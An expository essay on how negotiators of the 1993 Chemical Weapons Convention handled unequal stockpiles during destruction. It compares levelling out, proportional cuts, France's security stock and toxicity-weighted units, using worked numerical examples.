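# The Chemical Weapons Convention's order of destruction and the principle of levelling out

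## Why the order of destruction mattered

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans its members from developing, making, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Destruction takes years, and the states with weapons to destroy held very unequal stocks. The negotiators did not want joining to make any state less secure during those years. The Convention therefore contains an order of destruction, which sets out which chemical weapons a state must destroy, in what proportion and by when. The negotiators based it on what they called "the principle of levelling out", which they did not define. A staged reduction of AI development among unequal developers or states would raise the same problem of who gives up what first.

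### The weapons, and what the Geneva Protocol left legal

Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the OPCW, defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless a state holds them for permitted purposes and in amounts that fit those purposes. The definition also covers munitions designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions. A tank of nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon even if its owner has no shells to fill, and so is an empty shell built to carry the agent.

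Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in April 1915, when chlorine drifted from cylinders across the front near Ypres. Chlorine and phosgene destroy the lining of the lungs. Mustard gas, which followed in 1917, blisters the skin and injures the eyes and lungs. Nerve agents, which came out of German insecticide research in the late 1930s, block an enzyme that nerve signals depend on and can kill within minutes. Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* puts the First World War's chemical casualties at over a million, up to 100,000 of them fatal.

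Governments responded with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. The United States had first proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons, but according to Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, many states objected that this would favour countries that already had the weapons or knew how to make them. A technical committee found that many countries would not accept a ban on production either, so the Protocol banned only use. According to Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, it belongs to the laws of war and did not in itself constrain acquiring or stockpiling. It had 146 parties in April 2025. It also has no verification mechanism, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Geneva Protocol* notes.

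Some 40 states attached reservations when they joined the Protocol, keeping the right to answer a chemical attack in kind. Most governments came to regard it as a ban on first use only. Stockpiles were therefore legal, and their recognised purpose was to deter. The Second World War seemed to show that deterrence worked. Apart from Japan in China, the belligerents made almost no use of their chemical weapons, and Kenyon attributes this chiefly to fear of retaliation, particularly against civilians without adequate protection. That explanation is plausible, but there are others. Kenyon also mentions that the weapons were poorly suited to fast armoured warfare, and that both Roosevelt and Hitler were personally averse to using them first. Bernauer adds the influence of the Protocol itself.

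### From the Protocol to the Convention

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that had 40 member states by the late 1980s, negotiated the Convention. It took up chemical weapons in 1968, under an earlier name. Its members dealt with biological weapons first, in a separate 1972 convention that obliges its parties to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. Those negotiations stalled for years because the Western group demanded intrusive on-site inspections and the Eastern group rejected them. The United States and the Soviet Union held separate talks from 1976 to 1980. The two countries never produced the joint draft they had promised, but Kenyon traces several features of the later treaty to these talks, including the ten-year period for destruction.

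In 1984 the Conference gave a committee the mandate to negotiate a full treaty. The committee worked from a "rolling text", a draft that it updated each session, with disputed passages in brackets. Delegates began this work during the war between Iraq and Iran, in which Iraq made significant use of chemical weapons. In March of that year the UN Secretary-General had confirmed that mustard gas and nerve agent had been used in the war. Iraq's weapons were effective partly because Iran could give modern protective equipment to only a small proportion of its front-line troops.

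The Conference decides by consensus, so any member could hold up a destruction rule it thought dangerous to itself. The members reached agreement in September 1992. 130 states signed the Convention at a meeting in Paris that opened on 13 January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997 with 87 ratifications. The United States had ratified it four days earlier. Russia, which had inherited the Soviet stock, ratified it that November.

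The Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has three organs. All member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. Each state has one vote, and on matters of substance the Conference seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority. It elects an Executive Council of 41 states for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors.

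All three organs help oversee destruction. A state that has declared chemical weapons, called a possessor state, must submit an inventory and a general plan for destruction within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. Inspectors check the inventory at the storage sites, monitor the stores and keep a permanent presence at the destruction plants. The Council compares the plan with the order of destruction and consults any state whose plan does not conform. Only the Conference can grant a state more time, on the Council's recommendation. If the Council finds a breach, it can ask the state to correct it by a set date. In grave and urgent cases, it takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

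### Unequal stocks on the way to zero

Under Article IV, a possessor state must begin destruction within two years of joining and finish within ten years of the Convention's entry into force. After the Second World War, governments disposed of their stocks much faster because they dumped most of them at sea. The Convention forbids dumping in water, burial on land and burning in open pits. States must use specially designed plants, and inspectors must be able to verify what happens in them. Such plants are expensive. Bernauer reported at the end of 1989 that the Soviet Union intended to destroy part of its stock but lacked the capacity to do so. Some delegations thought better technology might allow a period shorter than ten years, but others did not want to reopen a compromise that had been hard to reach.

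During that decade, states would still hold very different quantities. Stocks are usually measured in agent tons, which are metric tons of the toxic chemical without its shell or container. Kenyon cites official figures of 40,000 agent tons for the Soviet Union and 29,000 for the United States at the end of the Cold War. French diplomats suggested 1,000 to 2,000 agent tons as the smallest stock with any military significance. By that measure, a state could have a militarily significant stock only a fortieth the size of the Soviet one.

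Suppose one state, Large, holds 40,000 agent tons and another, Small, holds 1,000. Both must reach zero in nine annual steps, the number in the 1989 draft, and a stock below 1,000 tons is too small to be useful in war.

One obvious rule is proportional reduction, under which every state destroys the same percentage of its declared stock by the same date, in this case a ninth of the original stock each year. Small drops below the 1,000-ton threshold as soon as it destroys its first ton, while Large stays above it until about three-quarters of the way through the ninth year. The exact threshold matters little. If 500 tons were a usable stock, Small would keep one for four and a half years, and Large until the last six weeks.

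Requiring equal tonnages would treat Small much worse, though it sounds just as fair. To finish on time, Large has to destroy about 4,444 tons a year. If Small must match it ton for ton, Small has nothing left in under twelve weeks, while Large still has 39,000 tons. If the pace is slowed to 111 tons a year so that Small's stock lasts the full nine years, Large needs 360 years to finish.

The negotiators used "levelling out" to mean bringing unequal stockpiles to about the same size before states destroy the last of them. The residual level is the equal quantity to which the large stockpiles are reduced. If the residual level is 1,000 tons at the end of the eighth year, a state with a large stockpile cuts down to that amount first while a state with a small stockpile waits, and both destroy what remains in the ninth year.

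| Agent tons left (Large / Small) | Start | After year 1 | After year 4 | After year 8 | After year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 40,000 / 1,000 | 35,556 / 889 | 22,222 / 556 | 4,444 / 111 | 0 / 0 |
| Equal tonnages until a stock runs out | 40,000 / 1,000 | 35,556 / 0 | 22,222 / 0 | 4,444 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Levelling out at 1,000 | 40,000 / 1,000 | 35,125 / 1,000 | 20,500 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0 / 0 |

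Large takes on a modest amount of extra work, destroying about a tenth more in each of the first eight years than it would under equal percentages. But it gives up assurance, because it has to destroy 39,000 tons before Small destroys any, and trust that Small will then do its part.

Under proportional reduction, the ratio between the two stocks stays at 40 to 1 until the end, and the gap in tons shrinks every year. Small is no worse off by either measure. The objection that proportional reduction harms Small depends on a further premise, that a stock stops deterring once it falls below some minimum size. France argued from that premise. Belgium favoured equal proportions, but conceded that states with small stockpiles might see proportional reduction as a threat and might need to leave the destruction of their stocks to the final phase. The delegations' competing rules were largely attempts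 to deal with this problem.

### Whose security, and against whom

The negotiators called the underlying aim undiminished security, meaning that no state should become less secure during the destruction period because it had joined the treaty. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Special Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1988), the order of destruction was to build on "undiminished security for all States during the entire destruction stage", whatever the composition or size of the stockpiles. The final treaty text, published by the OPCW, is weaker and falls well short of a guarantee. Its order of destruction "takes into account interests of States Parties for undiminished security", alongside confidence-building and the gradual gaining of experience, and the text no longer refers to the size of stockpiles.

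Governments also disagreed about what the phrase meant. According to Bernauer, Washington and Moscow thought first of the balance between themselves. France considered the two superpowers and several other countries that reportedly had a chemical capability. Many developing countries, especially in the Middle East, thought about their neighbours. An order of destruction that satisfied the superpowers could leave regional rivals badly out of balance.

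The treaty would bar states with no chemical weapons from acquiring any, but they would remain exposed until the last possessor had destroyed its stockpile. Levelling out would help them only by bringing the largest arsenals down sooner. In the example above, such a state would face 1,000 tons after eight years instead of 4,444. Many of these states cared more about gas masks and outside assistance because they had almost no protection against chemical attack.

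In 1989 the delegations had not yet settled whether the old right to retaliate might survive for the ten years of destruction, so a government had reason to count the weapons it would have left. There was also a case that the worry was exaggerated. In 1969 a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General had concluded that eliminating chemical and biological weapons would not detract from a country's security, and military opinion on the value of chemical weapons was divided. The final Convention makes the worry even harder to justify, because it forbids use under any circumstances, including retaliation, and allows no reservations. Small could not lawfully use the stock it was keeping, so the stock could deter only a government that thought Small might break the treaty or leave it if attacked.

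Other states' stocks were harder to count, so the negotiators had to write the rule without knowing how many states held chemical weapons. Bernauer records that at the end of 1989 only the United States and the Soviet Union had acknowledged possessing them. Kenyon mentions claims that up to twenty other states had a serious interest in acquiring them. France said that it had none, though many experts believed it had kept part of an older stock.

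This ignorance matters little for proportional reduction, because each state can work out its share from its own declaration, but levelling out requires a fixed tonnage. If Large had to come down to 1,000 tons by the end of year eight and Small turned out to hold 3,000, Small would then have three times as much as Large. If Small held only 100, Large would still have ten times as much. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on 5,000 tonnes each in 1990 because both had acknowledged their stocks and had already arranged to exchange data on them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, welcomed the agreement as the start of a new era. For all other states, the figures would arrive with the first declarations, after the rule was already in force.

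## Four proposals for protecting security during destruction

The Soviet Union and the United States, which had the largest stocks, took years to say in what order they wanted to destroy them. The Soviet treaty outline of 1982 did not address this, and the American draft of 1984 referred to a timetable in an annex that did not contain one. According to Bernauer, this nearly halted the talks on the order of destruction. Most of the ideas therefore came from other delegations, and he sorts them into four partly overlapping approaches. Every state could destroy a fixed fraction of its stock each year, the largest holders could reduce their stocks first, the most dangerous weapons could go first, or each state could keep a small stock almost to the end.

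The example of Large and Small needs a third state, Middle, to show how these rules differ. Large still has 40,000 agent tons and Small 1,000. Middle has 28,000, so Large and Middle roughly resemble the Soviet Union and the United States. All three must reach zero by the end of the tenth year.

### One ninth a year

Under the rolling text, a state had up to a year to begin destruction. It then had to destroy at least a ninth of its stock in each of nine annual periods, which comes to about 4,444 tons a year for Large, 3,111 for Middle and 111 for Small. Any state could go faster.

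Mongolia, a member of the socialist group in Geneva, also proposed a timetable based on ninths, in papers of April 1987 and January 1988. It wanted to sort the weapons into categories of similar effectiveness and require states to destroy a ninth of each category every year. Each state would choose its own sequence within a category.

The categories prevent a state from keeping all of one type of weapon while it destroys another. Suppose half of Large's stock is nerve agent and half is mustard gas. If Large only has to meet a single total, it can destroy mustard gas for more than four years and still have every ton of its nerve agent. With two categories, it has to destroy about 2,222 tons of each every year.

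Under Mongolia's timetable, the states' stocks would become equal only when all of them reached zero. Mongolia expected all states to have approximately equal quantities after eight or nine years, but after eight periods each would still have a ninth of its original stock, which is 4,444 tons for Large, 3,111 for Middle and 111 for Small.

The negotiators also considered a ceiling in tons, which would work differently from a fraction. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) contains an outline with a table for the largest quantity that any state could still hold at the end of each year. If the ceiling came down from 40,000 tons in nine equal steps, Large would have to destroy 4,444 tons a year, as before. Middle could wait until the third period, when the ceiling would drop below 28,000 tons, and Small would not have to destroy anything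 until the ninth. After eight periods, Large and Middle would have 4,444 tons each and Small would still have 1,000.

Bernauer describes the ceiling and the one-ninth minimum as parts of the same approach. A state can obey both by following whichever is stricter at each date, which for Small is always the one-ninth minimum. The ceiling would therefore protect Small only if the negotiators dropped the minimum for states already below the ceiling.

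A fixed fraction suited the large holders because none of them had to disarm ahead of the others, and each kept its relative position to the end. Belgium's 1986 proposal was similar and did not mention levelling out. France, the most prominent critic, objected that a rule of one ninth a year would level the stocks much too late.

### The largest holders first

*The order of destruction of chemical weapons* (Conference on Disarmament, 1988), a working paper by West Germany and Italy, treats undiminished security as the "basic yardstick" for any order of destruction. It proposes splitting the ten-year destruction period in half. In the first five years, only states with large stocks would destroy weapons, until they all reached the same residual level. Every possessor state would then destroy its remaining stocks in five equal annual steps.

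A formula gives the yearly cut for a large holder in the first half:

X = (A1 − A2) / 5

Here X is the quantity to destroy each year, A1 is the state's declared total stock, A2 is the residual level, and 5 is the number of years. With a residual level of 1,000 tons, Large must destroy (40,000 − 1,000) / 5 = 7,800 tons a year, Middle must destroy (28,000 − 1,000) / 5 = 5,400 tons a year, and Small destroys nothing. At the end of the fifth year all three have 1,000 tons, and from then on each destroys 200 tons a year.

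Small could not use the waiting period to build up its stock. Under the proposal, all production would stop as soon as the convention entered into force, and international inspectors would monitor every storage site and production plant. The large holders would report on their reductions every year. They could take up to a year to start, but the five-year deadline would not change. If Large took the full year, it would have to destroy its 39,000 tons in the remaining four years, at 9,750 tons a year.

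After the fifth year, all the parties would meet in a special session to review the results and the experience with inspections. Bernauer adds that the session could not change the timing of destruction or extend the transitional period. This is a weakness from Small's point of view, because it would have to start destroying its 1,000 tons even if Large still had 10,000 at the end of the fifth year. But a session with the power to delay destruction would have given every reluctant state a chance to keep its weapons, which the two governments presumably wanted to prevent.

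The proposal left two figures blank: the tonnage above which a stock counted as large, and the residual level. The rule works properly only if the two are the same. Suppose a large stock means more than 5,000 tons and the residual level is 1,000. A state with 4,000 tons would then destroy nothing for five years, and would end up with four times as much as a state that began with a large stock.

This rule probably appealed to West Germany because it reduces the total quantity of weapons quickly. West Germany lay on the border between the two alliances and had American chemical weapons on its territory. Under the rule, the three states start with 69,000 tons between them and have 3,000 after five years. If they destroyed one ninth a year instead, they would still have about 38,000 tons at that point, or about 31,000 if they had started a year earlier.

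The INF Treaty was also a recent precedent for asking the side with more weapons to give up more. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed it in December 1987, agreeing to abolish their land-based medium-range missiles, which required unequal cuts. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1988), Thorvald Stoltenberg, the foreign minister of Norway, which had no chemical weapons, said that a chemical weapons convention should follow the same principle.

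Neither superpower supported the West German and Italian proposal. One likely reason is the cost, since Large would need plants that could destroy 7,800 tons a year, three-quarters more than if it destroyed one ninth of its stockpile each year. After the fifth year, those plants would have only 200 tons a year to destroy. This would have been a serious problem for the Soviet Union, which was already short of destruction capacity. Another likely reason is that both superpowers would have had to come down to the level of third countries within five years without knowing how much those countries had. In 1989 Washington and Moscow settled on the eighth year for levelling out. In the example, this would reduce the amount Large had to destroy each year to 4,875 tons.

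### The most dangerous weapons first

China, France, Mexico and Argentina were among the countries that wanted the order of destruction to depend on how dangerous the weapons were. Nerve agents would be destroyed first, perhaps along with binary weapons, which keep two chemicals apart until the munition is in flight, when they react to form the poison. The least harmful chemicals would be destroyed last. This order was attractive to a country whose people had no gas masks, because a ton of nerve agent threatened it far more than a ton of a chemical that only incapacitates, and a rule based on tonnage treats the two alike.

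The effect on the balance between states depends on what each state has. Suppose nerve agent makes up half of Large's stock and all of Small's. If both must destroy their nerve agent first, Small ends up with nothing while Large still has 20,000 tons of mustard gas. The delegations recognised this problem and concluded that the rule would have to be combined with proportional reduction in phases, which would mean a return to a timetable similar to the Mongolian one.

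The rule would have been awkward for the United States too. It had just started to produce binary weapons, and in March 1988 its ambassador, Max Friedersdorf, told the Conference that production would continue. He said the United States would destroy all its older chemical weapons and end up with a smaller stock than before. If binary weapons had to be destroyed first, the United States would have had to give up its newest weapons before the old ones it was going to scrap anyway.

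The deadlines in the 1989 outline followed the opposite order. States had five years to destroy empty munitions, special equipment and weapons based on the less strictly controlled chemicals. They had ten years to destroy weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the nerve agents, but had to begin within the first year. The Soviet Union had suggested destroying the empty munitions and equipment by the end of the fourth year, because they take less time to destroy than filled munitions. Starting with the easy items gives states early experience and visible progress, but it keeps the most feared weapons in existence longest.

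### The French security stock

France put forward its first plan in 1985, in *Chemical weapons*. The plan divided the destruction period into a preparation phase and three stages, and no stage could begin until all the states concerned had met the requirements of the one before. The main holders would reach parity by the end of the fifth year. States taking part in the destruction of munitions would keep a militarily significant stock until the eighth year and destroy it in the last two.

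The condition for moving from one stage to the next would have given Small the protection that the West German and Italian proposal lacked, because Small could stop if Large fell behind. But it would also have allowed any one state to hold up everyone else, even through an honest delay at a single destruction plant.

Two years later France proposed a new plan, which focused on the small stock that each state would keep and called it the "security stock". *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* (1987), dated 11 June, sets out the plan. The French ambassador, Pierre Morel, presented it five days later, and the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Thirteenth Plenary Meeting* (1987) contains his full argument.

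Morel first argued that the convention had to provide security from the day it entered into force, not only after the last weapon was gone. Ten years, he said, was a very long time in the security of a state. The parties would not learn what others held until the declarations, a month after the convention took effect, when most of them would already have joined. They already knew that the stocks were very unequal. Any of the schedules under discussion would reduce the small stocks to insignificance in the first few years and leave a handful of large holders until the end. He said the convention would become a treaty for "the disarmament of disarmed countries", and compared this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members renounce them.

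He also worried that a technical failure or a political crisis could interrupt destruction halfway, leaving one or two states still with enough weapons to cope and the rest with none.

Some of the urgency came from how large France believed the stockpiles were. Morel spoke of tens of thousands of tons on one side and hundreds of thousands on the other. If the Soviet Union had held 200,000 tons and destroyed one ninth of it each year, it would still have had more than 22,000 tons with one year left. The official figure of 40,000 tons makes the imbalance much smaller but does not affect the argument about small stocks.

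France proposed letting every party keep a security stock of the same size, between 1,000 and 2,000 tons, until the end of the eighth year. A state could choose not to have one. States would destroy everything else during those eight years, then destroy their security stocks simultaneously over the last two. Morel wanted the stock to be at least twice the smallest militarily significant quantity, so that if states destroyed half of it in the ninth year, the other half would still be credible in the tenth. This suggests that France put the smallest militarily significant quantity at around 500 to 1,000 tons.

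The stocks were to consist only of munitions filled with V-agents, a family of nerve agents that includes VX. Inspectors would find a single type of weapon easier to monitor, and armies would need to prepare defences against only one. Each state could also run one production plant, under international control, to replace munitions that leaked or failed. Morel thought the plants would have a further benefit, because a state tempted to cheat or to stay outside the convention would know that the others could still produce.

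Keeping the storage sites secret was the most delicate part. If a state published where its security stock was, an enemy could destroy it in a surprise attack. Morel therefore preferred that each state put the location in a sealed envelope, to be opened only if another state demanded an inspection. A state could use up to five sites and could move the weapons, as long as it updated the envelope. At the end of the eighth year, the remaining envelopes would be opened and the stocks would come under international control. But France was willing to consider having states declare the sites publicly from the start.

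In the example, with a security stock of 1,000 tons, the plan requires Large to destroy 39,000 tons in eight years and Middle to destroy 27,000, or 4,875 and 3,375 tons a year if done in equal steps. The table compares this result with the other two rules. The cuts of one ninth start in the second year, and the others start in the first.

| Agent tons left (Large / Middle / Small) | End of year 5 | End of year 8 | End of year 9 | End of year 10 |
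|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth a year | 22,222 / 15,556 / 556 | 8,889 / 6,222 / 222 | 4,444 / 3,111 / 111 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Largest holders first | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 400 / 400 | 200 / 200 / 200 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Security stock | 15,625 / 11,125 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 500 / 500 / 500 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The West German and Italian proposal and the French one both bring the three states to 1,000 tons, but three years apart. The more important difference is that under the West German and Italian proposal, no state has a useful stock from the sixth year on, if 1,000 tons is the smallest useful amount. That is acceptable if the danger comes from the other states' declared stocks, which are equally small. But France was also thinking of states that cheated or never joined. Equality among the honest parties gives no protection against those states, so France wanted a deterrent to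 last as long as possible.

The difficulty with this argument is that after the tenth year, every party would have to face possible cheats and outsiders without any chemical weapons. It is not obvious why this would be tolerable in the eleventh year if it was intolerable in the sixth. The best answer is probably that by then inspectors would have had ten years to show that they could detect cheating, and more states would have joined. But in that case the security stock gives the parties more time before they give up their last weapons, and its value depends on how much they would learn in the extra three or four years.

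Morel had considered two other ways of dealing with unequal stocks. The United States and the Soviet Union could have reduced their stocks under a separate agreement before the convention took effect, or the first half of the ten years could have applied only to them. He rejected both, mainly because they would delay the convention at a time when chemical weapons were in danger of becoming commonplace. Bernauer adds that France thought agreement on them unlikely. Delay is a good objection to a separate agreement, but a much weaker one to the second option as West Germany and Italy proposed it nine months later, because their version applied the production ban and inspections to everyone from the beginning.

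### Objections and withdrawal

Pakistan, Poland and the Soviet Union were among the critics of the French plan. According to Bernauer, the main objections were that it would legalise a build-up of chemical weapons, spread them to more countries, make verification harder and go against the spirit of the negotiations.

The example shows how serious the first two were. Suppose Small's 1,000 tons are mustard gas, which would not qualify as a security stock. Small would have to destroy them and could then produce 1,000 tons of nerve agent, leaving it with a more dangerous arsenal than it had before it joined. A state with no chemical weapons could acquire the same quantity and a plant to make more. If the twenty other states with a reported interest in chemical weapons had each built a security stock of 2,000 tons, they would have had 40,000 tons between them, as much as the Soviet Union.

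Morel called the charge of proliferation a complete misunderstanding. He argued that there could be proliferation only in relation to a ban, and that no convention could force a sovereign state to join. If the security stocks made the convention fairer, he reasoned, more states would accept it and would then have to destroy everything within ten years. This is a reasonable answer for states that already have weapons and would otherwise stay out. But the plan also offered states without weapons a lawful way to acquire nerve agent and the skills to produce it, and they would keep those skills after the tenth year.

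The French plan would also have weakened verification. Under the other proposals, inspectors would know where all the declared weapons were and could monitor them continuously. If they found nerve agent munitions at an undeclared site, they could conclude that the state was cheating. Under the French plan, they would first have to open an envelope to check whether the site was one of five lawful ones.

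In his speech on 15 March 1988, the Soviet ambassador, Yuri Nazarkin, said of the plan only that allowing production after the convention entered into force would contradict the convention's purpose. The other delegations already knew the Soviet assessment, and he did not repeat it. On the unequal stocks, he pointed out that without a convention the arms race alone would determine their size. That is true, and it is a fair reply to anyone who compares the convention with a perfectly balanced world. It does not fully answer the French point, because a state that joins has to give up its deterrent, while states that stay out can keep theirs.

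In the same speech Nazarkin accepted the principle of levelling out, with the penultimate year of destruction as the date. Bernauer dates this change of position to 1987, but the meeting he cites took place in March 1988. Nazarkin's condition was that levelling out had to respect equal security for the parties and for the two alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He did not explain how to count the stocks. If each state came down to 1,000 tons, and both the United States and France had a stock, NATO would have 2,000 tons against the Soviet Union's 1,000. If the alliances had to be equal, the American and French stocks together could be no larger than the Soviet one, so France could have a stock only if the United States held less than the Soviet Union.

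The Americans objected. Friedersdorf said he could understand Moscow's hurry, since a quick agreement would "freeze its chemical weapons advantage in place for many years". He also complained that the Soviet Union had given only a vague figure for its stock, "not more than 50,000 tonnes". His first complaint was fair about proportional reduction. In the example, Large starts with 12,000 tons more than Middle and still has 1,333 more after eight of the nine periods, and the ratio between them never changes. Levelling out in the ninth year would end the advantage, but only about a year before everyone reached zero. France also said the ninth year was too late.

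France continued to pursue its plan for a time. The special report of the Conference on Disarmament (1988) lists a French paper of 7 April, three weeks after Nazarkin's speech, with amendments that would have written security stocks into the draft convention. But the other delegations still reacted negatively, and France had withdrawn the plan by the end of 1989. Morel chaired the committee on chemical weapons that year. His government still opposed declaring the location of stocks early, and it had not said whether it would accept levelling out in the eighth year.

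By then levelling out had wide support. The outline of February 1989 based the order of destruction on levelling out and undiminished security, and mentioned the West German and Italian proposal in a footnote. In another footnote, one unnamed delegation was concerned about the very large disproportion between stocks during the transitional period. In the next footnote, others replied that levelling out by a certain date could solve the problem. The outline did not give the date or the level, and its table of yearly ceilings was empty.

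## Measuring unlike stockpiles in one unit

A treaty that requires a state to destroy a ninth of its stockpile each year has to specify how to measure that ninth. One stockpile may contain nerve agent in artillery shells, mustard gas in storage tanks, empty bombs and spraying equipment. The negotiators therefore needed a comparison factor, which is a common unit for measuring unlike weapons. The choice of unit affects which weapons a state can keep longest, although Bernauer describes it as a rather technical matter. If states have to level out their stocks, the unit also affects which state is counted as having the larger one.

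### Toxicity as a weight

China's *Destruction of chemical weapons* (1985) was among the working papers that favoured destruction in phases, in quantities fixed by an agreed method. The Chinese delegation proposed multiplying the weight of each agent by its toxicity to get a "stockpile equivalent". Toxicity came from the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Because a stronger poison has a smaller lethal dose, the calculation has to use the inverse of the dose to give a more dangerous stock a higher figure. The formula then converted each state's share back into tons of agent to destroy in each phase.

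Spain proposed a similar unit, "quantities of equivalent risk", which also used the median incapacitating dose, the dose that puts half of those exposed out of action. A unit based only on deaths greatly undervalues mustard gas, which injures many more people than it kills.

Belgium's *Order of elimination of chemical weapons stocks* (1986) adopted the Chinese combination of weight and toxicity but expressed the result in tons of mustard gas. If a nerve agent is 20 times as toxic as mustard, one ton of it counts as 20 tons of "mustard equivalent". A state would add up its lethal agents in this unit and divide the total by the number of destruction periods to find the minimum it had to destroy in each period. Belgium kept a separate account for chemicals that are harmful but not normally lethal, so there was no need to decide how many tons of an incapacitating chemical equaled a ton of nerve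 agent.

### A stock of nerve agent and mustard

Suppose Small's 1,000 tons consist of 300 tons of nerve agent and 700 tons of mustard, and the nerve agent is 20 times as toxic as mustard. In mustard equivalent, the stock is 300 × 20 + 700 = 6,700 tons. The nerve agent makes up 30 per cent of the stock by weight and about 90 per cent by mustard equivalent.

If the rule required each state to destroy one ninth of its stock by weight each year, without separate categories, Small could destroy its mustard first, just as Large could with its mixed stock. After six years it would have met every target and destroyed two-thirds of its stock by weight, but only a tenth by mustard equivalent. A government that distrusts its neighbours has good reason to do this, because it wants to keep its most useful weapons as long as possible.

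One ninth of the stock is 744 tons of mustard equivalent. Small's 700 tons of mustard fall just short of that first-year target, so it has to start on its nerve agent almost immediately. But the weighting also lets Small destroy only nerve agent, about 37 tons a year, which counts as 744 tons of mustard, and still have all its mustard after eight years. The remaining mustard would not reassure a neighbour whose troops had as little protective equipment as Iran's had in the war with Iraq.

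The table shows Small's stock after six of the nine annual periods. In the last row, nerve agent and mustard are in separate categories, and Small has to destroy a ninth of each every year.

| Unit and sequence | Tons of nerve agent left | Tons of mustard left |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, mustard first | 300 | 33 |
| Mustard equivalent, mustard first | 112 | 0 |
| Mustard equivalent, nerve agent first | 77 | 700 |
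| Weight, with separate categories | 100 | 233 |

### Disputes over the coefficients

The coefficient of 20 in this example is an assumption. A treaty based on toxicity would need an agreed coefficient for every agent, and governments would have an interest in the result. Small's mustard would cover its targets for about 20 months if the coefficient for nerve agent were 10, and for six months if it were 40.

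The coefficient matters more when the rule compares one state with another. Suppose one state has 2,000 tons of mustard and its neighbour has 100 tons of nerve agent. At a coefficient of 20, their stockpiles count as equal. At 10, the first state's stockpile counts as twice the size of its neighbour's, and at 40 it counts as half the size. If the state with the larger stockpile has to disarm first, the coefficient determines which state that is.

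The negotiators could not simply look up toxicity figures because, as Bernauer points out, the published ones often came from different test methods. A Spanish working paper in the UN library mentions several methods for aerosols alone, including one from an American labelling law that uses rats, rabbits and guinea pigs in a test chamber. The delegations had some basis for solving this problem, because they had unanimously adopted recommended test procedures in 1982.

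But even with a standard test, the result depends on how the poison enters the body. The February 1989 draft of the Conference on Disarmament measured the lethal dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight for injection under the skin, and as the concentration in the air multiplied by the minutes of exposure for inhalation. It classed a chemical as "super-toxic" if its median lethal dose was at most 0.5 by injection or 2,000 by inhalation. Weaker poisons were "other lethal chemicals", up to a limit of 10 by injection or 20,000 by inhalation. A chemical at the upper limit for "other lethal chemicals" is therefore 20 times weaker than one at the super-toxic limit by injection, but only ten times weaker by inhalation. A treaty that weighted stocks by toxicity would have had to choose between such figures or combine them.

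Even the toxicity of mustard, which Belgium used as its unit, was not fully settled. According to a footnote in the draft, the limits might need slight changes to keep mustard in the super-toxic class once its toxicity had been measured by the agreed method. If mustard proved a quarter more toxic than the negotiators had assumed, the coefficients for all other agents would fall by a fifth.

Toxicity is also only part of what makes a weapon useful. The coefficient is the same for nerve agent in a corroded shell and in a new one, so a state could still meet its targets by destroying its worst shells first. To prevent this, the negotiators would have needed to add coefficients for the condition of the weapon, the type of munition and the means of delivery, and each would have been open to the same kind of dispute.

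### Mongolia's case for plain mass

Mongolia argued that equivalence factors would be complicated and difficult to apply. It preferred to measure chemicals in metric tons, and empty munitions by the tons of chemical they were built to hold. Its timetable would deal with differences in effectiveness through categories that took account of toxicity, whether munitions were filled, and whether chemicals were in munitions or bulk storage. Binary weapons had their own subcategories. Governments could correct the classification after seeing each other's declarations.

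Categories are a cruder alternative to coefficients. Every ton within a category counts the same, and a state cannot make up for a shortfall in one category by destroying more in another. The negotiators would need to know a chemical's toxicity only well enough to assign it to a category, so they would have much less to argue about. However, a state could still destroy the least useful weapons in each category first. Narrower categories would limit this, but delegations would have more boundaries to negotiate.

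Both approaches were still in the negotiating documents in August 1989. A bracketed passage in the rolling text would have required each state to destroy a ninth of its stock "in measure of stockpile equivalent and/or equivalent mustard weight". The outline of the order of destruction, in an appendix, measured chemicals by agent weight, munitions by fill volume and equipment by number of items. According to Bernauer, the delegations had not considered in more detail how to compare stocks because they had not agreed on the basic principles of the order of destruction.

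### The Convention's units

The final Convention uses the simpler units. In the text published by the OPCW, the comparison factor for Category 2, which covers weapons based on chemicals outside Schedule 1, is the weight of the chemicals. Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and devices, which states measure by nominal fill volume in cubic metres, and special equipment, which they count by the item.

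Volume is a better measure than a count of munitions. Suppose a state has 1,000 empty shells that hold three litres each and ten spray tanks that hold 300 litres each. Each group has a capacity of three cubic metres. By number, however, the shells are 99 per cent of the total, so the state could meet almost any target without destroying a single tank. Counting equipment by the item has the same weakness.

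The Convention specifies no comparison factor for Category 1, the weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals. But it requires states to destroy a percentage of these weapons by each deadline, and it converts binary weapons into tonnes of agent for this purpose. The 1989 outline had also specified weight, so the natural reading is that Category 1 weapons are compared by weight.

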